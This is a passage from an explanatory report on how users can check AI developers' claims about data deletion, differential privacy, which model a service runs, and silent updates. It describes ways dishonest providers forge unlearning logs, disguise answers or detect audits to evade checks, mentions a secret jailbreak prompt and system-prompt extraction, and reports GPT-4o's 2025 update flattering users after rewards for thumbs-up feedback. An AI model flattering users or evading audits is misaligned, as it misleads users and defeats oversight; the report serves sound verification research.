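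Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. Writers can watermark their text by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key, then look for the same preference in a model's output. This can work even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. They can also get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Both methods can show that a developer used somebody's data but, like canaries, can't show that the data was left out. Akgül and colleagues prefer developers to commit to their data before training, since later tests can't reliably confirm or refute that a record was used.

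### What it means to delete data from a model

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular training data's influence from a finished model, which erasing the stored file does not achieve.

In exact unlearning, the developer retrains from scratch without the deleted data. One method reduces the computation by dividing the data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. If there are 20 parts of equal size, the developer has to retrain only the model whose part contained the patient's letter, which is about a twentieth of the work.

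In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing weights to resemble what retraining would have produced. For example, it could record how much each batch of examples changed the weights and later subtract the changes made by batches that included the letter. But those changes also influenced every later step, which subtraction doesn't undo. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one, but it assumes that the loss is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley for training to descend into. The losses of deep neural networks generally aren't convex.

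Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can define deletion by looking at the weights, because different data can produce the same weights. Each training step uses only the average gradient of its batch of examples. Suppose a model has a single weight, now 10, and a learning rate of 0.1. One batch contains the patient's letter, with gradient 5, and another letter with gradient 1. A second batch contains two other people's letters, with gradients 2 and 4. Both averages are 3, so both batches give the same new weight:

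10 − 0.1 × (1 + 5)/2 = 9.7

10 − 0.1 × (2 + 4)/2 = 9.7

A developer that trained on the first batch could log the second instead. Anyone who replayed the step would get 9.7 and conclude that the developer had never used the patient's letter. If unlearning requires only that the weights could have come from training without her letter, the developer has already unlearned it without doing anything.

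Real models have many weights, and a replacement batch has to match the average gradient for all of them at once. Thudi and colleagues show that this gets easier as batches grow. The variance of a batch's average gradient is σ²/b, where σ² is the variance for single examples and b is the batch size, so large random batches from the same source have nearly the same average. They tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, removing one example by trying many random replacement batches and keeping the closest. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights were about 10⁻⁶ away from the logged ones.

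They conclude that a developer can claim only to have followed a particular deletion procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit whether it did. Their argument is strongest against definitions that compare one set of weights with another. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) gives a stricter definition of exact unlearning, in which the procedure must produce every possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining would. This definition already describes a procedure, but a user who sees only one set of weights can't check those probabilities. The paper acknowledges that such definitions are generally not auditable.

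### How easily could a developer forge the log?

Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that exact forgeries are hard to produce. They give conditions that a checker can test at any saved point in training. If the conditions hold, no other batch of data leads to exactly the same weights at that step. The conditions held at every point the researchers sampled, including points that earlier work had classed as forgeable. The results differ because the earlier work allowed small errors, which Baluta and colleagues found grow during training until the final models differ noticeably.

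A checker who follows this approach must reject any error at all. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) point out that this is realistic only if the checker has the original hardware and software. They measured how much honest replays differ for four models with up to 5.7 million weights, and compared this with the errors that forgeries leave.

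For the digit-reading network, replaying a step on the same type of GPU gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, and on a different type about 10⁻⁷. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than those from an honest replay, so an informed checker would catch the forgery easily. If a patient wants one letter deleted, the forger's task is much easier because the rest of the batch can stay the same. With batches of 100 and bfloat16, a low-precision number format, the errors from replacing one example were sometimes no larger than those from an honest replay. But the errors varied a lot during training, and the forger has to replace the letter every time it appears, so a large error at any one of those steps could expose the forgery. A language model may be trained on most of its text only once, in which case the forger would have only one step to fake.

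The checker also has to choose how much error to tolerate. Settings that make training exactly repeatable reduced the error to zero on the same type of GPU, but it was about 10⁻⁶ on a different type. A checker who tolerated only 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject a genuine log from a different type of GPU. Tolerating 10⁻⁶ might let through forgeries as good as those of Thudi and colleagues, though the two teams' experiments differed.

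Suliman and colleagues conjecture that exact forgeries are computationally infeasible even for simple models, though nobody has proved this. Infinitely many batches may give the right average, but the forger needs one made of valid examples, such as images whose pixels lie between 0 and 255. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates limits on the size of the set of replacement examples that would pass, but it assumes smoother loss functions than many networks have.

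### Tests that a dishonest developer can pass

A developer could also retrain the model instead of forging a log, but choose the data so that the model learns much the same things as before. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, tested this on image classifiers. Whenever a batch would have contained a deleted image, they substituted the most similar remaining image of the same class. The log is then genuine, so a checker who replays it finds no forgery.

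They also tested the method against a check in which users plant a backdoor in their own data, ask the developer to delete that data, and see whether the trigger still works. On three datasets, the check accepted dishonestly retrained models with a probability of at least 99.7%, almost exactly the same as for honestly retrained ones. It almost never accepted a model that had not been retrained.

The dishonest developer gained very little by cheating. On the deleted images, the dishonest models scored within about 1.2 points of the honest ones on a 100-point accuracy measure, and they took slightly longer to train. When the deletions were unevenly spread across classes, the dishonest models did 1 to 3 points better on new images, but scores varied by more than that from one run to the next. The dishonest developer passed the backdoor check largely because its model had lost the planted behaviour.

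Their second method, which altered an old log without full retraining, kept nearly all of the original model's accuracy on the deleted images. But it failed the backdoor check, and it passed the replay check only with a tolerance of about 10⁻³, far above the noise that Suliman and colleagues found in ordinary 32-bit training.

Checks that look only at a model's answers are much easier to defeat. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, put a gate in front of an unchanged model. When someone submitted an image on the deletion list, the gate returned the kind of answer the model gives for a similar image it had never trained on. For requests to delete a whole class, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into an answer. These tricks defeated existing checks in about 97% of cases. The clinic's provider could similarly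 filter out any request that mentions the patient.

*Really Unlearned?* (2024) describes ways to pass existing checks and proposes a new one that uses "trigger" records and a "reaction" record. The model's result on the reaction record depends on whether the triggers were in training. Users ask the developer to delete the triggers, then test the reaction record, so a developer that only disguises the answers for the triggers should fail. The user has to prepare these records before training, as with a canary.

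Zhou and colleagues instead compare the internal activity of the old and new models. Their method takes four measurements, including how far an image's internal representation has moved and whether it still has the same neighbours, for the deleted images and for an equal number of images the developer was allowed to keep. It accepts the deletion if at least two measurements show more change in the deleted images than in the kept ones, by more than chance would explain. The method was correct in 95% to 99% of cases on average and rejected more than 99% of the faked deletions.

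This is much better evidence than the model's answers, but the checker needs access to both models, as well as software that accurately reports their internal activity. Zhou and colleagues assume the software does so. The experiments used image classifiers. A change in how the model represents a record doesn't by itself show that nobody could recover information about that record.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even a developer that honestly retrains from scratch can't show an outsider that it did so, so developers need to design deletion systems that produce evidence. The paper's method improved performance on the remaining data in one standard test and slightly reduced it in another. The paper tests for leaks only with black-box membership inference and leaves attackers who adapt to the method for future work.

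Even if the patient's letter is really deleted, she may not be fully protected. *Forget Unlearning* shows that records can become linked when people request deletions because of something a published model revealed. If the model revealed part of her letter and ten relatives then withdrew their own records, the remaining data would still reflect the letter's contents after it was deleted. The paper argues that protecting deleted records therefore requires protecting records while they are still in use.

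### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be the training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes the patient's letter. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Many practical versions add a tiny allowance, δ, for cases where the limit fails.

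With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a result that has a 10% chance without the patient's letter can have at most a 27% chance with it. Someone who thought the letter was equally likely to be in the data or not could become at most 73% sure (2.72 / 3.72), no matter how they analyzed the model. With ε = 8, that limit rises to 99.97%, so the guarantee rules out very little.

The number also depends on what counts as one record. If ε = 1 protects a single letter and the patient has ten letters in the data, the limit for all ten is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

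The usual training method shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. The shrinking limits how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise hides the small movement it does cause. More noise gives a smaller ε but generally a less accurate model.

Nobody can determine ε from the finished weights, because the formula compares the probabilities of results across many possible runs. An algorithm with no noise might by chance produce the same weights as a private one. Thudi and colleagues compare this with their conclusion about deletion, since both guarantees are properties of the algorithm, not its output. The clinic therefore has to trust that the developer limited the gradients, added enough noise and counted the patient's letters correctly.

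Auditors can test a claimed ε by training with and without canaries and seeing how well membership inference detects the difference. If δ is zero, differential privacy requires

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

Suppose an attack detects 40% of the canaries that were in the training data and raises false alarms for 2% of those that weren't. Then e^ε must be at least 40/2 = 20, so ε is at least 3.0. If the auditors used enough canaries to rule out luck, they have disproved a claim that ε = 1. If the attack detects only 3% with the same false alarm rate, they have shown only that ε is at least 0.4, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, because a better attack might detect more.

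Such audits are good at finding programming errors, for example noise that is ten times too small. They are worse at catching dishonesty because the auditors usually need the developer to insert the canaries or run the training program. A developer could add the noise in the audited run and leave it out when training the clinic's model. A proof of training could rule this out only if it also covered the random numbers, as with the backdoor hidden in a model's random weights.

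## Can a user tell which model is answering?

Evidence about how a developer trained a model, or deleted data from it, helps the clinic only if that model is the one summarising its letters, which was the clinic's fifth assumption. In model substitution, a provider answers requests with a model other than the one it names. An outsider can test for this by comparing the provider's answers with those from a genuine copy of the named model, but has much less to compare without a copy.

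Providers that swap models usually do it for money. A provider can charge for a large model and send the requests to a smaller one. It can also quantise the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model takes up a quarter of the space, so one with 70 billion weights fits on one large GPU instead of two. A reseller can claim to sell access to another company's expensive model while running a free one. Some substitutions are less sinister. Cai and colleagues point out that a busy provider may reroute requests to a variant with spare capacity, although the customer still doesn't get what it paid for.

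### Asking the model its name

Users cannot reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. A model can give its name only if the name appeared in its training data or standing instructions, and the provider writes those instructions.

Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models questions such as "Who are you?", 500 times each. The answers gave a family name and a maker, for example Gemma and Google DeepMind, but not the version. When asked about their size or compression, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The researchers then used system prompts to tell three of the models that they were Llama, made by Meta. Those models identified themselves correctly much less often, though one still sometimes said that Mistral AI had trained it. A dishonest provider could prevent such answers by detecting the question and returning a prepared reply.

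### Comparing two sets of answers

Examining how a model writes is a better test than asking it what it is. But a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two identical copies give different answers to the same prompt. Turning off the randomness doesn't solve this. When Cai and colleagues tried it with two models on 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

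Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare the overall pattern of many answers. The tester runs a reference copy, which is the named model on a machine the tester trusts, and collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both the reference copy and the service. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. If S is the average similarity over many pairs, the test calculates

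D = S(service, service) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(service, reference)

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but an answer from the service and one from the reference copy agree at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the service runs the same model as the reference copy, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. To see whether a value of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service fails the test.

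The test's median power, or chance of catching a real difference, was 77.4% in simulations with compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies ran in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one company's offering of what it claimed was one of four Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed the test, and some gave answers as far from those of Meta's published model as an entirely different model's would be. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

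A failed test shows that the answers differ but doesn't show why. The company might have compressed the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no audited company heard of the work before publication.

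### The rank test

Gao and colleagues' test sends the same prompt to the service several times, which a provider might notice. The five-step test in Zhu, Ye and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the service, and it uses prompts that real people have typed into a chatbot.

1. The tester sends each of 100 prompts to the service once.
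2. For each prompt, the tester collects 100 answers from the reference copy, using the same settings.
3. The tester scores every answer by how unexpected its words are. At each token, the reference copy puts all possible next tokens in order of likelihood, and the token that actually appears has a place in that order. The score is the average logarithm of those places, so an answer full of unlikely tokens scores high.
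4. The tester finds the rank of the service's answer, which is the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower. Ties are split at random. If 12 score lower, the rank is 0.12.
5. The tester checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the genuine model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers, so it is equally likely to take any rank among them. If the service runs something else, the ranks of its answers will tend to cluster.

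With n ranks in ascending order, the test measures how far each one is from its place in a perfectly even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Five evenly spaced ranks would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose one service produces ranks of 0.12, 0.31, 0.48, 0.74 and 0.90. These are very close to even spacing, so ω² is only about 0.02. A second service produces 0.55, 0.71, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.97. All its answers rank as more surprising than most of the reference copy's own, and ω² is about 0.55. With five ranks, a genuine model would exceed roughly 0.44 only 5% of the time, so the second service fails the test.

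Zhu and colleagues measured each test's power while varying the substitute's share of the answers from none to all. They summarised the results for each test as the area under the curve of power against that share. The area would be 1 for a test that caught every substitution, however rare, and about 0.05 for a test that did no better than chance, because each test was allowed a 5% false alarm rate.

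| Named model and its substitute | Rank test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 4-bit copy | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit copy | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 9B, 4-bit copy | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3B, 8-bit copy | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test partly detects the 4-bit copies, but it does no better than guessing on 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. A copy whose answers are this hard to tell from the original's will often be just as useful. But a user with unusual prompts, such as hospital letters, can't be sure from a test on ordinary chat that the copy will work as well for them.

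The rank test caught hidden instructions much more easily, scoring between 0.858 and 0.895 when the researchers added a secret prompt designed to remove a model's safety restrictions. This sensitivity would be awkward for the clinic, whose reseller has a legitimate reason to add instructions about summarising letters. The test might well flag those too.

### Mixed answers and honest differences

A provider that expects an audit can use a substitute model for only some of its answers. Cai and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when about 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy of the model. The provider can also try to detect audits, sending questions it recognises from a well-known benchmark to the genuine model and all others to a cheaper one.

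The rank test's main advantage is that it uses ordinary prompts, which make the second trick harder. But Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knew how it worked. Such a provider might learn which prompts tend to produce suspicious ranks and send only those to the genuine model.

Some services also return the probability of each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, because even mild compression of the model changes them. But many providers don't release them, and those that do could stop in order to avoid scrutiny.

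Honest providers also change a model's answers without changing the model. They choose their own temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. They may also discourage repetition or add default instructions, usually without telling anyone. A test that mistakes these changes for a different model is of little use. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, set the thresholds of both tests high enough to clear an honest provider using any of 16 to 19 plausible settings. With 200 requests, neither test then caught a provider that substituted 10% of its answers. The company had adapted both tests and was comparing them with its own method, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

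The company's method distinguishes an unusual setting, which shifts all the answers a little, from occasional substitution, which makes a few answers very odd. It finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain far more surprising than they should be. On 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. With requests like those of an ordinary user, it never caught 10% substitution and caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time. A provider that has kept the previous version could therefore use it for some requests with little risk of detection.

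### What auditors found at resellers

All the tests so far need the model's weights. Many popular models are closed, meaning the developer never releases the weights, but an auditor can still compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to people who can't reach the official service or don't want to pay its prices. The researchers found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 academic papers, so those papers' results may describe models other than the ones they name. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four had shut down by publication.

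The team audited three of the resellers between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. The main method was fingerprinting, in which the auditor asks a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a list of numbers, and looks for the closest match in a library of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the reseller claimed to sell. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did. One reseller charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but the answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

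The researchers also tried the method on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. If it were as accurate in real use, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one failure on average, so it would be surprising if all 11 failures were mistakes.

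Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can support a claim that a model was substituted but does not prove it. At two resellers, for example, the fingerprint of "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a model with only 9 billion weights. Yet those endpoints scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. The researchers acknowledge that such a small model should have done far worse, and suggest that a substitute can sometimes score nearly as well on standard tests. It seems at least as likely that the fingerprint matched the wrong model, because the library can only return a model it contains, and the closest match may not be a good one.

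The opposite error, in which a service passes an identity check but performs badly, is more worrying for a clinic. On questions from a medical licensing exam, the official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly, compared with about 37% at all three resellers. Yet the fingerprint identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three. The researchers guess that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money.

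Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relation between a reseller's price and how much accuracy its customers lost, though with so few endpoints they could have detected only a strong one. They recommend that anyone who must use a reseller test both its accuracy and its fingerprint, and keep testing, because a reseller can change models at any time.

### When only the developer has the model

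Fingerprints of closed models may improve. *KBF* (2026) describes one based on the limits of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 test substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. But it also treats the official service as genuine. If the developer substitutes a cheaper model, the reference changes too, and a reseller that relays the official service's answers will still pass the test.

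Only the developer has a copy of a closed model, so nobody else can run an equality test on the developer's own service. A customer can save today's answers and compare them with next month's, which may reveal a change. But the comparison can't show that today's answers came from the model that produced the developer's published test results.

The developer could label its answers. OpenAI attaches a "system_fingerprint" field meant to identify the configuration that produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of this field over two months, covering six model names. They conclude that it does not reliably identify a fixed system, even for dated versions that are supposed to stay the same. Part of the difficulty is that the provider can change the standing instructions, filters and serving software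 without changing the weights. Even if a label were stable, users would have to trust the developer that it was accurate. Attestation by secure hardware would be better evidence, if the developer offered it.

Several developers of closed services keep a model's full chain of thought private and show users only a short summary of it. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose checking such services by hiding a watermark in the summary.

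Before the service opens, an independent auditor gets access to each model the provider plans to offer. The auditor picks a secret list of tokens for each one and trains a small add-on that makes the model use the listed tokens slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning. Later, the auditor needs only the published summary and the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. If C is the number of listed tokens in the summary, the auditor calculates

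Z = (C − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. Suppose genuine summaries of 150 tokens contain 60 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A summary with only 39 is 3.5 standard deviations too low, and the auditor would conclude that another model probably wrote it.

According to the researchers, the check reliably detects a switch to a model of a different family or size, raises few false alarms, and barely affects the quality of the answers. It is less reliable if the provider heavily rewrites the summaries or trains another model to imitate them.

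The provider has to cooperate from the start, so the scheme would suit a regulator or a large customer that can make cooperation a condition of a contract. A more basic weakness is that the watermark is in the summary, not in the answer that the clinic's doctors act on. A provider could have the named model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say their method can't rule this out unless something else ties the summary to the answer.

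### A tested version and a released version

Even a perfect equality test shows only that a service matches its reference copy, which may not be the version that produced the advertised results.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked very high on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The leaderboard version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the version people could download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers missed it. Users then noticed that the leaderboard version gave longer and chattier answers than the one they had. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. It also tested the released version, which ranked far lower.

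A customer who chose Maverick for its leaderboard score would have been misled, even though nobody had substituted a model in the sense used so far. A company that served the released version would have passed every test in this section. Because the weights were public, LMArena could run the released version itself and publish a second score. For a closed model, a leaderboard's operator has to test whatever version the developer provides.

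## Can a user tell what an update has changed?

Even if the clinic could confirm which model summarised its letters, the developer could later change that model. The clinic's sixth assumption was that updates preserve what the developer promised. To check this, the clinic would have to notice that something had changed, then find out whether the change affected its summaries. Researchers now have cheap ways to detect a change, at least for some services, but finding out whether it affects a user's results takes a test designed around that user's work.

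### What can change behind one name

A developer can fine-tune a model's weights or store them at a lower numerical precision. Without changing the weights, it can also rewrite the hidden instructions, adjust the safety filters, add tools or a memory of past conversations, or change which server or model handles each request. Any of these changes can alter the answers while the product's name stays the same.

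Companies that build software on a model usually reach it through an API, a connection that lets their programs send requests. Each request names a model. Some names are aliases, which the model's developer can point at a different model. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, "gpt-5.6" is an alias for "gpt-5.6-sol". Google gives two weeks' notice by email when it moves a "latest" alias to a new release. An alias can also refer to different models on different platforms. Anthropic lists "opus" in Claude Code, its programming tool, as Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry.

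Other names are fixed, but developers make different promises about them. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would not change fixed versions in ways that affected their outputs, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives the most detailed promise, which is that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID but may change the infrastructure that serves the model.

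| What can change | Does Anthropic's fixed model ID cover it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Numerical precision | Not mentioned, though the promise covers "configuration" |
| Hidden instructions | API customers write their own; in its apps, Anthropic changes them periodically |
| Safety filters | No |
| Routing of requests | No |
| Tools and memory | Not mentioned; they mostly belong to the application around the model |

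If answers change under a fixed ID, Anthropic says, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

### Compared with software updates

Software companies usually sign each new version of a program, and the user's computer can check the signature. Some companies also list every release in a public log, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute, so that they can't secretly give one customer a different version. Release notes describe the changes, and a user who dislikes a change can often delay the update or go back to the old version.

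Users of a hosted model never receive a file, so they have no signature to check and nothing to look up in a log. The developer can also serve different versions to different people at the same time, as OpenAI routinely does when it tests an update on a small number of users. The developer can roll back an update, but a customer can stay on a fixed version only until the developer retires it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers normally get at least six months' notice before a generally available model is retired, but may get only two weeks for a preview. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 will shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later.

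Hosted models have release notes, and some developers publish their models' hidden instructions. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core instructions for its apps. Some chats with web search turned off use that version. Other chats, including those with web search turned on, use versions not included there.

Attestation by secure hardware could do much of what signatures and logs do, but it would show only that a model had changed, not how. With medical software, a programmer can compare the source code of two releases and confirm that the part that calculates doses is the same. Most of the numbers usually differ between two versions of a model's weights, and nobody can tell what the differences do by reading them.

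### Updates that went wrong

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It rewrote the hidden instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

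In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It did not announce the update because it expected users to notice little difference. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

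Pliny the Liberator, the researcher whose text got around DeepSeek's restrictions, claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions from before and after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that he found differences that could have caused the flattery. Even if his copies were accurate, he may have been wrong about the cause, because OpenAI attributes the flattery mainly to training and had rewritten the instructions to reduce it.

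Two and a half weeks later, somebody changed the hidden instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa in its public replies. By 16 May, xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" (The Decoder, 2025).

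According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February. The company promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and started publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now comment on each published change, but they can't confirm that the published text is what Grok receives.

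Anthropic's faults of August 2025 were harder to notice because they affected only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

1. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users suffered much more than others.
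2. On 25 August, a faulty setting began to make unsuitable tokens likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English answers. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
3. Also on 25 August, new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, which sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic removed the code from the first affected model on 4 September and from another on 12 September, after users reported problems.

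Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic published its full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. None of the faults was in the weights, so a fixed model ID would not have protected users.

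Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made to Claude Code in 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten long delays, and told users so in the program. It reversed this on 7 April after they complained. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour, but a bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, leaving Claude without a record of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed four days later after broader tests showed a 3% drop in one measure of quality.

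The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Staff did not notice it, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions. One user, Stella Laurenzo, had better evidence because she could compare old sessions with new ones. She analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she claimed but closely matches the symptoms she reported. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so customers who ran their own software on a fixed version would have avoided all three problems.

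### Detecting a change from outside

The most obvious way to detect a change is to ask the same questions at intervals and compare the scores. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023) and found large falls on some tasks. Many readers took this as proof that the model was getting worse, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. In one test, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and every number tested was. The older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one "not prime", so the score collapsed even though neither version could reliably tell primes from other numbers.

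Repeated benchmarks are also expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method uses a prompt consisting of the single letter "x". The tester asks for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, and repeats this to get an average for each token. If āᵢ is the average for token i, and n is the number of tokens, the test calculates

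S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

Suppose two tokens averaged −0.60 and −0.90 last week, and both average −0.70 this week. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, so S = 0.15. These values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server processes many users' requests together. The tester therefore shuffles the two weeks' results, as in Gao and colleagues' test, to see how often chance alone gives a value as large as 0.15.

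The researchers compared three methods on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They had fine-tuned some copies, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
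| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The team then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. It asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The suspected changes are therefore unconfirmed, but the researchers set a strict threshold, so they may also have missed small changes. The method also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

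*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only the model's answers. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most likely token. On some prompts, though, two tokens are almost tied, and rounding or other small disturbances on the server determine which one it chooses. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

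To find such prompts, the tester sends random tokens to the service three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later asks each one three more times. If an unchanged model gives each of two answers half the time, all three new answers to a prompt will be the same with probability 1/4. Three identical answers to one prompt are therefore weak evidence of a change, but the chance of getting them on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

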